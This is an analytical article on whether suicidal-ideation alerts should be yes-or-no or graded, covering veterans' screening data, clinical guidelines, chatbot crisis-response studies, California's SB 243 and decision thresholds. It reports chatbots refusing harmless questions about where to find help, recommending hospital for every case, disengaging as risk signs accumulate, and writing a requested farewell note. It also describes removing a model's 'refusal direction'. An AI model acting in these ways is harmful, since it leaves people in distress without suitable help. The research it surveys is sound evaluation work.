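Clinicians feared being held responsible if they sent a patient home after a high-risk alert and the patient then died. This fear makes a yes-or-no alert hard to ignore and hard to act on sensibly. The safest course for the clinician is to refer every flagged patient, which crowds emergency departments even though the alert was meant to prompt a conversation. Nine groups already described sending patients for emergency evaluation or admission as part of current practice, while only two mentioned making a safety plan, a short written list of steps and contacts for a crisis.

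However, more than half of the participants (21 of 40) said they already received too many automated alerts, and 14 received more than 20 a week. Ideation alerts would add to these, and in the example above only 1 in 83 ideation alerts precedes a suicide.

The lower half of the table roughly lists what a yes-or-no label leaves out. For example, a clinician who could see that Tomas's plan was new could justify treating that alert as more urgent than the earlier ones. However, these were reactions to a prototype from volunteers at one hospital. They show what clinicians expect to go wrong, but finding out how often it does would require a system in daily use.

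### Three stages for four million veterans

The US veterans' health system has tried to avoid both errors by screening in stages. From 2018, the first stage was PHQ-9 item 9. Patients who answered positively then took the C-SSRS screener, which was positive if they reported a method, an intent to act, a plan, or suicidal behaviour in the past three months. Patients who screened positive on it were to have a full evaluation by a clinician, on the same day in outpatient clinics and within 24 hours in emergency departments.

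Bahraini, Brenner and colleagues (2020) counted the first year's results in *Assessment of Rates of Suicide Risk Screening and Prevalence of Positive Screening*.

| Stage | Outpatient clinics | Emergency and urgent care |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans screened with item 9 | 4,101,685 | 1,044,056 |
| Positive on item 9 | 142,632 (3.5%) | 37,761 (3.6%) |
| Positive on the C-SSRS screener | 17,000 (0.4%) | 21,909 (2.1%) |
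| High acute risk, among those with a recorded full evaluation | 8.5% | 34.1% |

The share of patients who answered the first question, item 9, positively was nearly the same in the two settings, at 3.5% and 3.6%. At the second stage, among patients with a positive screener, 45% in outpatient clinics and 79% in emergency care reported some intent to act, and 17% and 49%, respectively, reported a plan with intent. A manager who divided staff by the item 9 results would have treated the two settings as equally urgent.

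Staging also reduces the number of urgent evaluations. Of the 97,226 outpatients who went on to the C-SSRS screener, 80,226 screened negative and did not need a full evaluation that day, though they still had a grade that a clinician could respond to.

Together, the yes-or-no stages work as a graded scale with a different response at each step, but the scale grades severity and leaves out frequency. Mara would be positive on item 9 and negative on the screener, and so would Tomas before he began to plan. Item 9 recorded how much more often Tomas had the thoughts, but the rule for passing to the next stage ignored it.

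In November 2020 the VA dropped item 9 from the process, made the C-SSRS screener the first step, and required it every year for all patients. In *VA’s implementation of universal screening and evaluation*, Gujral, Bahraini and colleagues (2023) followed 1.65 million veterans who had used mental health services in 2019. In the first year of the new policy, 2.5% had a positive C-SSRS screener, and about 80% of those had a full evaluation within the same month. The shorter process gets to questions about method and intent sooner, but clinicians no longer learn from it how often the thoughts come.

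### Responding too little

The same records are the best available evidence on the opposite harm, delayed care for someone with a plan. In the first year, 45,406 outpatients with a positive answer to item 9 had no C-SSRS screener on record. About 1,700 of them went straight to a full evaluation, and some of the rest were probably assessed in ways the records don't show, because clinicians could use other methods of follow-up in the first months. Among those who did have the screener, 3% reported a plan with intent. If the same share applied to the 45,406 without one, about 1,400 of them would have had a plan with intent.

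A yes-or-no alert makes such gaps harder to manage because staff can't use it to decide which missing follow-up to pursue first. Bahraini and colleagues studied who was screened but did not track later suicide attempts, so nobody knows how many of these veterans came to harm.

### The evaluations and the deaths that followed

A later study, *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* (Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues, 2025), did follow them by linking 269,374 full evaluations of 153,736 patients to death records. The evaluation form covers 43 topics, including warning signs and protective factors such as social support. Clinicians mark each as present or absent and then rate the patient's acute and chronic risk.

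Suicidal ideation was marked as present in 67% of evaluations, so at this last stage the answer to the yes-or-no item was again yes for most of them. Of the 144 evaluations followed by suicide within 30 days, 128 had recorded ideation, and after adjustment for everything else on the form, ideation was still associated with about three times the rate of suicide. But 180,285 evaluations with ideation were not followed by suicide in that time, so the chance of suicide within 30 days of an evaluation that recorded ideation was about 1 in 1,400.

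The graded rating should have done better. It ranked patients in the right order:

| Clinician's rating of acute risk | Evaluations | Followed by suicide within 30 days | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 186,743 | 73 | 1 in 2,560 |
| Intermediate | 63,282 | 47 | 1 in 1,350 |
| High | 19,183 | 24 | 1 in 800 |

Even so, half of the deaths followed a rating of low acute risk. Over a full year, 385 of the patients died by suicide, and 133 of them had at least one evaluation that rated both their acute and chronic risk as low. Based on the published counts, the AUC for suicide within 30 days is about 0.60 for the three-level acute rating and about 0.61 for the yes-or-no entry for ideation. The three-level rating ranked patients no better than the yes-or-no entry, even though a professional assigned it after a long evaluation.

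That comparison doesn't settle whether grades are useful, for two reasons. Patients rated as high risk probably got more care, including hospital admission, and if that care worked, the rating would look worse than it was. The rating also sums up 43 items, and only a few were clearly related to suicide once the others were taken into account. None of the 14 protective factors were, so a clinician who lowered a patient's rating because of a supportive family was relying on a factor that made no detectable difference in these data.

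### The case against risk tiers

In England, NICE's *Self-harm* (2022), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence guideline on caring for people who have harmed themselves, advises against using risk assessment tools or scales to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. It also advises against sorting people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, the assessment should instead focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe, now and in the long term.

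Statistically, adding information has not made prediction much more accurate. Bjureberg and colleagues cite reviews by the teams of Carter and Large, among others, to support the conclusion that no available assessment predicts suicide well enough. McHugh and colleagues, whose team included Large, compared a simple "yes" to ideation with earlier meta-analyses of risk scales and of models that combine many risk factors. In psychiatric settings, the scales and models had odds ratios, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values similar to those of the simple "yes". If a twenty-item scale does about as well as one question, accuracy is limited by the rarity of suicide and the weakness of all known predictors, and grading the same information more finely can't change that.

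Taylor, Steeg and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items in the prediction of repetition*, tested the scales item by item on 483 visits to five English hospitals after self-harm, 30% of which were followed by another within six months. The items came from five scales and had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.65. A new scale that the researchers built from the best items had an AUC of 0.56. It flagged so many people that only 31.5% of those flagged came back, hardly more than the 30% overall.

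Two other measures did better. The clinician and the patient had each answered one question, rating from 1 to 10 how likely another episode was within six months. The clinicians' ratings had an AUC of 0.74 and the patients' had 0.71. So the most accurate measures in a study often cited against risk scales were graded.

The comparison also put the new scale at an unnecessary disadvantage, because the researchers reduced it to yes or no, counting anyone with at least one item as positive. Its reported AUC is almost exactly the average of its sensitivity (92.7%) and specificity (21.3%), as expected for a test with a single cut-off. A count of the items might have ranked patients better. The outcome measured was further self-harm, which is far more common than suicide and easier to predict.

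NHS England has since gone further than NICE. Its guidance calls fixed risk categories "unacceptable", according to NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction*, a summary for family doctors. One of its reasons is that 80% of mental health patients who died by suicide had been judged low risk at their last contact. This shows that a low rating must never be a reason to withhold help. It is weaker evidence about whether the ratings distinguish between levels of risk, because that depends on how many patients were rated low. If 95% were, the other 5% would account for 20% of the deaths, and their risk would be nearly five times that of the patients rated low.

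### Grades that choose the care

Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that NICE's review included very little of the available evidence, yet the guideline drew firm conclusions about how poorly the tools predict. They argue that the evidence leaves the tools' accuracy uncertain and does not justify a ban.

Another reply is that severity grades can guide care now, even though the tools predict badly. Someone with a plan and some intent needs different help today from someone with a passing wish to be dead, even if neither is likely to die this year. The first may need company tonight, help to make their surroundings safer, and a call tomorrow. The second may need treatment for depression and another conversation in two weeks. A severity grade describes the person's present state, as a pain score does, so a clinician can act on it without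 predicting what will happen.

The veterans' system works partly on this principle. *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models’ recognition of veteran suicide risk* explains that clinicians there use a table linking each level of acute and chronic risk to recommended treatment. NICE's wording rules out such a table for people who have harmed themselves, since it forbids using risk categories to decide who gets treatment.

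The two positions are closer than they seem if the grade decides only how quickly a person gets help and what kind, never whether they get it. NICE mainly worries that patients with low scores will be sent home without help, and the 133 veterans rated low on both scales show that this worry is justified. The veterans' table also depends on a global judgement of risk, which clinicians make poorly. A grade taken directly from the patient's answers, such as "has a plan, began this week, can't put the thoughts aside", would describe the need without that judgement. None of the studies above tested whether patients do better when clinics match care to such answers, so trials are needed.

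### Leaving ideation out

Some researchers would rely much less on suicidal ideation, whether graded or not. *Suicide Crisis Syndrome* (2025) sets out the case for a new psychiatric diagnosis of the acute state before an attempt. Proponents of the diagnosis argue that ideation is too easy to hide and too changeable, since it can appear minutes before an attempt or never. They also argue that people now have to judge their own danger at the worst moment of their lives.

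The diagnosis therefore leaves out suicidal thoughts deliberately. It requires a persistent, intense feeling of frantic hopelessness or entrapment, together with at least one symptom from each of four groups:

- disturbed emotion, such as severe emotional pain or extreme anxiety;
- loss of control over thinking, such as rumination that the person can't stop;
- hyperarousal, such as agitation or insomnia;
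- sudden social withdrawal, including evasiveness with others.

This could help with people who deny having suicidal thoughts, since grading ideation can't identify them. In the New England study, poor control over suicidal thoughts was linked to attempts soon after discharge. The second group of symptoms involves a similar loss of control but can be assessed without asking about suicide.

But the proposed diagnosis is itself either present or absent. Its proponents see that as an advantage, because a clear category prompts clinicians to act. It would also again flag far more people than will die by suicide. In an international survey during the pandemic, the share of people above the questionnaire's cut-off ranged from 3.6% in Israel to 16.2% in Poland, and was 14.1% in the United States. Out of 10,000 Americans, about 1,410 would be positive, while one or two die by suicide in a year. Even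 if everyone who died had the syndrome, that would be roughly one death a year for every 950 positives. Clinicians would make the diagnosis more sparingly than a questionnaire does, and mostly in hospitals, where the risk is higher, so there should be fewer positives for each death in practice.

Validation is also incomplete. The proponents have tested the full clinician's checklist only through stand-in items from other scales, although a shorter version has its own validation. The earlier questionnaires behind the diagnosis produced a graded total, and among psychiatric inpatients its average fell from 103 at admission to 53 at discharge. Those two numbers would show a clinician how much the patients had improved, whereas a diagnosis would show only which patients had met the threshold.

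## What do chatbots do with a yes-or-no signal?

When a clinic gets an alert about suicidal ideation, a trained person can ask the patient what is behind it, but usually nobody else is in the conversation when someone tells a general chatbot about the same thoughts. The chatbot has to detect the ideation, judge how serious it is and produce a suitable reply, and it can fail at any of these steps.

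### From message to helpline

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes several layers of safeguards in ChatGPT. Since early 2023, the company has trained its models to refuse requests for self-harm instructions and to respond with empathy. Separate classifiers block replies that break the safety rules, with stronger protections for minors and for people who have not logged in. If a user expresses suicidal intent, the model should suggest professional help and refer them to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, or an international directory of helplines elsewhere.

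The August 2025 page describes human review only for users who seemed to be planning to harm someone else. OpenAI could then ban the account or, if the threat was imminent, contact the police. It did not report self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. The referral was therefore the last step for someone like Tomas, who would have had to make the call himself.

OpenAI acknowledged that some harmful content had got through, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. The system only blocks or allows the reply, whatever score the classifier gives. The safeguards also became less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might give a helpline number when a user first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that broke the rules.

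Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that in September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before they answer. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also uses classifiers to screen for signs of crisis and offer support during the conversation, according to its statement in Axios' *Study* (2026).

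OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later addition to ChatGPT called "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses them if a later conversation raises a serious concern. In OpenAI's tests on suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations, performance on safe responses improved by 39%. The notes go further than a flag on one message, but OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time and designed them for acute danger, so they would not record that Tomas has had suicidal thoughts for three years.

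### Who counts in OpenAI's 0.15%?

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages, or 5 in 10,000, contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

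These two figures differ in definition as well as unit. The figure for users roughly covers people at levels 4 and 5 of the C-SSRS who write openly about a plan or intent. It leaves out passive ideation, active ideation without a plan or intent, and anything a user only hints at. It would not include Mara, or Tomas in the years before he began to plan, even if he had written about his thoughts every day. The figure for messages includes milder and less direct signs, but one person in crisis can send dozens of messages. Neither figure gives the number of users with any suicidal ideation.

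The 0.15% is also a weekly rate that doesn't link users from one week to the next, so it could be mostly the same people every week or different people each time. Those two situations would call for different kinds of help.

OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to count. If a classifier found 90% of the 1,500 people in every million and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, only 12% of its flags would be right. If it wrongly flagged 0.1%, about 57% would be right. OpenAI gives no error rates for its detection system, so outsiders can't tell how much they affect its estimate.

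The company also uses a yes-or-no standard to evaluate its chatbot's replies. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated tests rated the updated GPT-5 as 91% compliant with the desired behavior, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who rated replies as desirable or undesirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A single compliance rate doesn't show whether the model responds differently to a passing wish to be dead than to a suicide plan.

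### Questions ranked by risk

McBain and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots' answers change with the level of risk. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels, from very low risk (such as a question about statistics) to very high. The researchers put each question to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 100 times each, and recorded whether each of the 9,000 replies answered the question directly.

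None of the chatbots directly answered any very-high-risk question, according to *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a summary of published tests on the website of the app Veisund. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions, while Gemini answered them 25% of the time. ChatGPT directly answered 73% of low-risk questions and 78% of high-risk ones, as Psychiatric News (2025) also reported. ChatGPT declined most questions about coping and treatment, including harmless ones about where to find help.

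The models' refusals at the highest risk level show that they recognised the most dangerous questions, but below that level ChatGPT's answers did not become more cautious as the risk rose. It behaved much like a classifier with a single cut-off between high and very high risk. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between very-low-risk questions and the three middle levels. This is limited evidence that the levels were treated equally, because the test averaged only six questions per level. The clinicians also ranked the questions and not the people asking them, so a student and a person with a suicide plan could ask the same low-risk question about statistics.

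These models date from 2024. *Beyond Simulations* later reused the 30 questions to compare Ash, a mental health chatbot, with three GPT models, and again recorded only whether each answer was direct.

Chatbots have also graded suicide risk badly. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, describes a comparison of ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini with professionals who used the veterans' health system's risk table. According to the review, the chatbots together underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute. GPT-4o rated each veteran's risk but recommended hospital for all of them, whatever the rating.

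### Withdrawing as the signs add up

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 mental health professionals and trainees played five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, a model whose training data and code are public. Each message disclosed one more of seven risk factors, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or past suicidal ideation. The participants then marked whether each of the 829 replies named the risk, expressed empathy, encouraged the user to seek support, gave a specific resource, or invited the user to continue talking.

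The model nearly always expressed empathy, but only 14% of its replies invited the user to say more. Invitations became rarer as the conversation continued. For a message about past self-injury without suicidal intent, the researchers estimated that an invitation was 16% as likely on the seventh turn as on the first. Over the same turns, the model became more likely to name the risk. More signs of danger therefore led it to recognize the risk more often but engage with the user less, which is a failure of response.

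The replies to past suicidal ideation support the same conclusion. On the first turn, the model explicitly named the risk in an estimated 27% of cases, the lowest rate for any factor the researchers report. Yet the odds that it gave a specific resource, such as a helpline, were 27 times as high as for hopelessness. The model evidently reacted to the ideation, but often by giving a resource without directly acknowledging what the person had disclosed.

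The design can't fully separate the effect of risk from the effect of conversation length. Every turn added exactly one risk factor, and the researchers ran no comparison with neutral messages, so the model might withdraw from any long conversation. They also tested only one model, which few people use as a chatbot.

A smaller seven-day test suggests that the problem is wider. Moen describes a 2026 study of three scenarios in which suicide risk rose from day to day. ChatGPT suggested human support in 85.7% of its daily records, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 76.2%, and the companion app Replika in 9.5%. On the last and most dangerous day, ChatGPT did so in all nine runs, Replika in one, and DeepSeek in only four, a lower rate than its average over the week. With nine runs per chatbot, the exact rates are uncertain.

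### Recognising a crisis without a full response

Nix reported in TIME (*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, October 2026) on new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources. This fits the results of *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test by the company Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each one, they finalised a checklist of 6 to 20 things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. Three language models then marked the final replies of 25 chatbots against the checklists.

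| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model on that task |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |

In 36,337 scored conversations, a model met all of the researchers' criteria for identifying the crisis. In 35.3% of these, it still missed at least one step that the clinicians wanted it to take on resources.

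"Failed to refer" is still too strong a summary of most of these cases. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of them and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, though only 82% did so in the final reply. If those rates hold across the 35.3%, about 2% of recognised crises got no route to help at all and about 6% got none in the final reply. Most of the others got incomplete or generic advice, such as a helpline number without the specific safety step the scenario needed. Someone with a passing wish to be dead might not need that step, but someone with a plan often would.

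Models scored about the same on average whether the user was planning self-harm (70.0%) or already acting on it (71.9%). Each conversation had its own checklist, so similar scores mean that the models met a similar share of what clinicians asked for, not that they gave the same replies.

One service's filter did respond to degree, but more to how heated the language was than to how much danger the user was in. The service returned an empty reply to 34.2% of conversations in which the user's agitation was escalating and to 0.8% of those about suicide planning. A test that counted only harmful replies would score every empty reply as safe.

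The models may also disagree with clinicians about what a good reply is. Rein and colleagues showed 22 models pairs of replies, one of which met a criterion that the model's own reply had missed. When told the criterion, the models usually picked the reply that met it. Otherwise, they usually preferred the other one. Such cases accounted for 85% of the score the models had lost. The models sometimes defended leaving out a resource as the better choice. They could be right in some conversations, because the researchers didn't test which reply helps people more. Longer replies also scored higher, which favours models that write a lot.

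A reply can also include a referral and still do harm. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. Axios reported that newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide, but that they might urge a user to seek support and, in the same reply, write the farewell note the user had requested. A yes-or-no check for a helpline number would pass such a reply.

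Chatbots still have trouble detecting risk when the signs are indirect. For a benchmark by the company Mpathic, 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was subtle or emerged slowly. Tomas's guarded messages would be an example.

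### What happens when a model gets the label

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to passing an ideation classifier's output to a chatbot. The study gave eight language models 3,247 posts from three collections, including 1,504 from SuicideWatch, under four conditions: the post alone, with a label, with a response protocol that clinicians had helped to write, or with both. Another model then checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information.

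When given only the label, models refused less often, but their replies did not reliably improve. On the SuicideWatch posts, four of the eight models got significantly worse and none got significantly better.

| Model | Replies with a fault, post alone | Replies with a fault, post and label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39.4% | 56.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.7% | 64.4% |
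| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 71.8% |

With both the label and the protocol, the share of faulty replies fell to between 1.9% and 3.3% across the eight models. The protocol alone did nearly as well, reducing faults significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons. Instructions on how to respond improved the replies much more than a label marking the post as about suicide.

The labels for the SuicideWatch posts were themes such as loneliness and feeling like a burden. The other two collections had plain annotations for self-harm, which are closer to a binary label, and their results were mixed. For Gemma-3-27B on posts from X, the label reduced the share of replies that ignored the person's distress from 11.9% to 6.2%, but raised the share with wrong information from 13.6% to 63.2%. These errors included irrelevant support resources and unnecessary advice to escalate, which resembles the excessive response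 that clinicians fear.

The protocol has three grades. In a crisis, the model should put immediate safety and crisis services first. For elevated concern, it should validate the person's feelings and check directly whether they are safe. For standard concern, it should converse with empathy and avoid unnecessary escalation. But the experiment doesn't show that the grades caused the improvement. When models had both the label and the protocol, they graded every SuicideWatch post as a crisis and every post from the other collections as elevated concern. A protocol with one good set of instructions might have done as well. Also, a model judged the faults against a checklist, and nobody measured how people in distress would receive the replies.

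Goel and colleagues also looked for the cause of refusals in the models' internal activity. Earlier research had found that many models have a "refusal direction", a pattern of activity that is stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The researchers located this direction in six models using general harmful and harmless instructions, none about suicide. In the two models that refused most, the strength of this pattern predicted which suicidal disclosures they would refuse, with AUCs between 0.73 and 0.93. When the researchers removed the direction from Phi-4-mini, explicit refusals in a selected set of SuicideWatch posts fell from 19.7% to 0.5%.

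A model may therefore turn away a person in distress through the same mechanism that makes it reject a dangerous request. But stopping the refusal made the replies worse. The share with a fault rose from 44.7% to 71.4%, and fewer replies mentioned the risk of suicide.

### Asking the next question

Unlike a moderation endpoint, a chatbot can ask the user for details. In principle, it could turn a "yes" into something like a C-SSRS rating within a few messages.

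In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots ask about risk. They ran 125 configurations of 33 models through 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, which involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or no risk. Nearly all configurations scored close to 100 on clinical judgement, averaging 99.8. Scores for exploring the risk, which includes finding out how immediate it is and what protects the person, averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. The weaker models sounded supportive but didn't gather the information needed to tell a passing thought from a plan.

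Many older or more specialised chatbots seem not to ask about suicidal thoughts. In a 2025 test that Moen describes, researchers sent 29 chatbots the same messages, which moved from passive thoughts to a stated plan. Only five ever asked directly about suicidal thoughts. None met the full standard for a crisis response, and 14 failed even a relaxed one.

The overall scores in *K-Bench*, which reach 98.96, can't be compared directly with the median of 71.4% in *DistressBench* because the two tests measure different things. Vowels and colleagues did not penalise a model for steps the conversation never reached, which could include safety planning and referral. Rein and colleagues marked the last reply against everything the clinicians wanted for that scenario.

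Clinicians also find suicide risk hard to grade. When they independently rated its severity in the *K-Bench* transcripts, pairs of clinicians gave the same level only 65.7% of the time, the lowest agreement for any of the four types of risk. Across all types, most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, especially "high" and "imminent". A chatbot that asks good questions would still need a rule for cases that clinicians would rate differently.

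### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service. According to CalMatters' *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* (2025), the law covers ChatGPT.

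Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must publish its details. If a user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", the protocol must provide a notice referring them to a crisis service. This trigger is yes-or-no, so the required notice can be the same for Mara and Tomas. An operator may do more, such as ask about a plan, but the law doesn't require it. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

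The law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not define these terms. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* treats this as a duty to detect ideation, which a yes-or-no flag can do. "Measuring" could mean more, since a measurement usually gives an amount. The rest of the law favours reading it as detection, because none of the other duties depends on the severity, frequency or duration of ideation.

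A binary flag could therefore probably satisfy the law if the operator has evidence for it. Clinics already use yes-or-no questions backed by published evidence, such as the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions. But evidence that a question works in an emergency department doesn't apply to software that reads chat messages. An operator would need to compare its flag with clinical assessments of the same users, or at least with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. A moderation score that hasn't been tested this way would be a weak basis for compliance, particularly if the operator also used it to grade severity.

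From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referral notices they issued and which protocols they use to detect and respond to suicidal ideation. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. The number of notices will be hard to interpret. Suppose two services each have 1,000 users with passive ideation and 100 with a plan. A service that shows each of them one notice reports 1,100, while a service that shows one only to users with a plan reports 100. The second would seem to have fewer people in danger, although it missed most of those with ideation. If it showed each person with a plan 11 notices, both services would report 1,100.

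According to a July 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often suicidal ideation occurred and to have regular third-party audits. The final law requires neither. Operators would have had to define suicidal ideation to count it, and auditors could have tested the flag used for the count.

One reporting duty may discourage graded assessment. Operators must describe their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". A cautious company could respond by having its chatbot drop the subject after the referral, without asking whether the person has a plan. Judd and colleagues cite research indicating that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not cause suicidal ideation and may reduce it.

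More detailed measurement would also intrude further on users' privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that, to comply, operators may have to analyse conversations and might also keep sensitive mental health information. A record of how often someone thinks about suicide, and for how many years, reveals much more than a count of notices.

### Other states and the FDA

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation and referring users to crisis services. Judd and colleagues note that Illinois instead prohibited language models from providing mental health services. A ban on AI therapy doesn't settle what a general chatbot should do when a user brings up suicide unprompted.

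The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked its digital health advisory committee to consider generative AI for mental health in November 2025. According to Moen, the committee thought current AI systems could not reliably detect suicidality. Results from *K-Bench* and *DistressBench* are more favourable on overt signs, but they come from simulated conversations, and Mpathic's results on subtle signs support the committee's doubt. The committee only advises the agency. Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended use, so a general chatbot whose maker doesn't offer it as a treatment may fall outside the FDA's rules.

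## When is a yes-or-no output enough?

California's law requires one response to suicidal ideation, a referral notice. A yes-or-no output is enough for a service that has only one response. It is also enough for a clinic where every alert leads a clinician to ask the patient more questions. The clinician should ask both Mara and Tomas those questions, so a grade would not change what happens next.

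A simple rule is also easier to teach and check. A new nurse can learn "every positive answer means a conversation today" in a minute, and a manager can check the records to see whether staff followed it. Because every positive answer was supposed to lead to a second screen, researchers could count the veterans who had none on record. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, generally prefer to give clinicians a continuous risk estimate. But they accept that risk groups tied to a recommended action help in emergencies, when there is little time to deliberate.

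Grades can also do harm if staff do less for people with low grades, since many of the suicides after veterans' evaluations followed a low rating. A review by Matthew Spittal and colleagues (2025) found that machine learning predicts suicide and self-harm poorly, no better than older risk scales. They recommend that everyone treated in hospital after self-harm get an assessment of needs, treatment of changeable risk factors, and aftercare shown to work. A service that does this doesn't need a classifier to decide who gets that care.

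### Where to put the threshold

If a service does have to choose, the threshold should depend on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a person needs the action, C_FP the cost of a needless action and C_FN the cost of a missed case. For simplicity, assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is better when

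(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the service should act when

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that these costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness, not just money. Only their ratio affects the threshold. If missing a case is 19 times as bad as a needless conversation, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Standard classifiers use 50%, which implies that a needless conversation is as bad as a missed case.

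Some harm usually remains even after a correct decision, because an action rarely helps everyone who needs it. Wynants and colleagues allow for this by replacing C_FN with the harm that acting prevents. In their example of surgery for ovarian cancer, they estimate that 95% of patients with a missed cancer die or suffer severe illness, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is found, a difference of 80 percentage points. Needless surgery seriously harms 5% of patients without cancer. The threshold is therefore 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%. By the same reasoning, a suicide prevention service should set a higher threshold for an action that helps less.

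If an action is a small enough burden, the service might as well offer it to everyone. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide*, a study of people prescribed treatment for opioid dependence, compared a prediction model with screening everyone. The two did about equally well up to a threshold of 0.06%, which means accepting nearly 1,700 needless screens for each case found. The model did better only at higher thresholds.

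### A yes-or-no action still benefits from a graded label

Even when the only choice is whether to act, the grades can change the decision. Suppose a service that makes outreach calls is willing to call 299 people who would not attempt suicide within 30 days to reach one who otherwise would. It would then call anyone whose 30-day risk is at least 1 in 300, or about 33 per 10,000. The 299 is invented, but the risks in the table come from the 2016 study of PHQ-9 item 9.

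| Answer to item 9 | Attempts within 30 days, per 10,000 | Call? |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.4 | No |
| Several days | 22.0 | No |
| More than half the days | 43.2 | Yes |
| Nearly every day | 75.5 | Yes |
| Any positive answer (yes-or-no label) | 34.1 | Yes |

With the original answers, the service would call after 72,632 questionnaires. With only a yes-or-no label, it would have to use the average risk across all 204,405 positive questionnaires. That average is just above its threshold, so it would call after every one, including 131,773 calls that would not be worth making by its own standard. If the service were willing to make 999 needless calls for each timely one, both versions of the data would lead to the same calls. But a developer who merges the answers can't know which threshold each service will choose.

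A yes-or-no label also treats every missed case as equally bad, although missing someone with a plan is worse than missing someone with a passing wish to be dead. Elkan recommends training a model on the data as they are and considering how bad each kind of error is only when making the decision. That advice is about the balance of positive and negative examples, but the same reasoning applies to merging grades, because merging puts a decision about who counts as a case into the training data.

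### Three responses need two thresholds

Most services can respond in more than one way. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. *Predicting treatment resistance from first-episode psychosis using routinely collected clinical information* applied the same idea in psychiatry, setting a 10% risk of treatment resistance as the threshold for close monitoring and 50% for starting clozapine, an antipsychotic with rare but serious risks.

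Suppose a crisis service can offer resources, follow up soon, or evaluate the person today. Each step up is a separate decision with its own downsides, which are hypothetical in this example.

| Step up | Who needs it | Cost if needless | Cost if missed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow up soon instead of only offering resources | Anyone with ideation | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Evaluate today instead of following up soon | Anyone with a plan and intent | 10 | 40 | 20% |

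With one threshold, the service could use only two of its three responses. One threshold would still be enough if the middle response made no difference, for example if a follow-up call helped no more than a leaflet.

Now suppose that five people write to the service one morning and that it has two same-day appointments. These probabilities are invented too.

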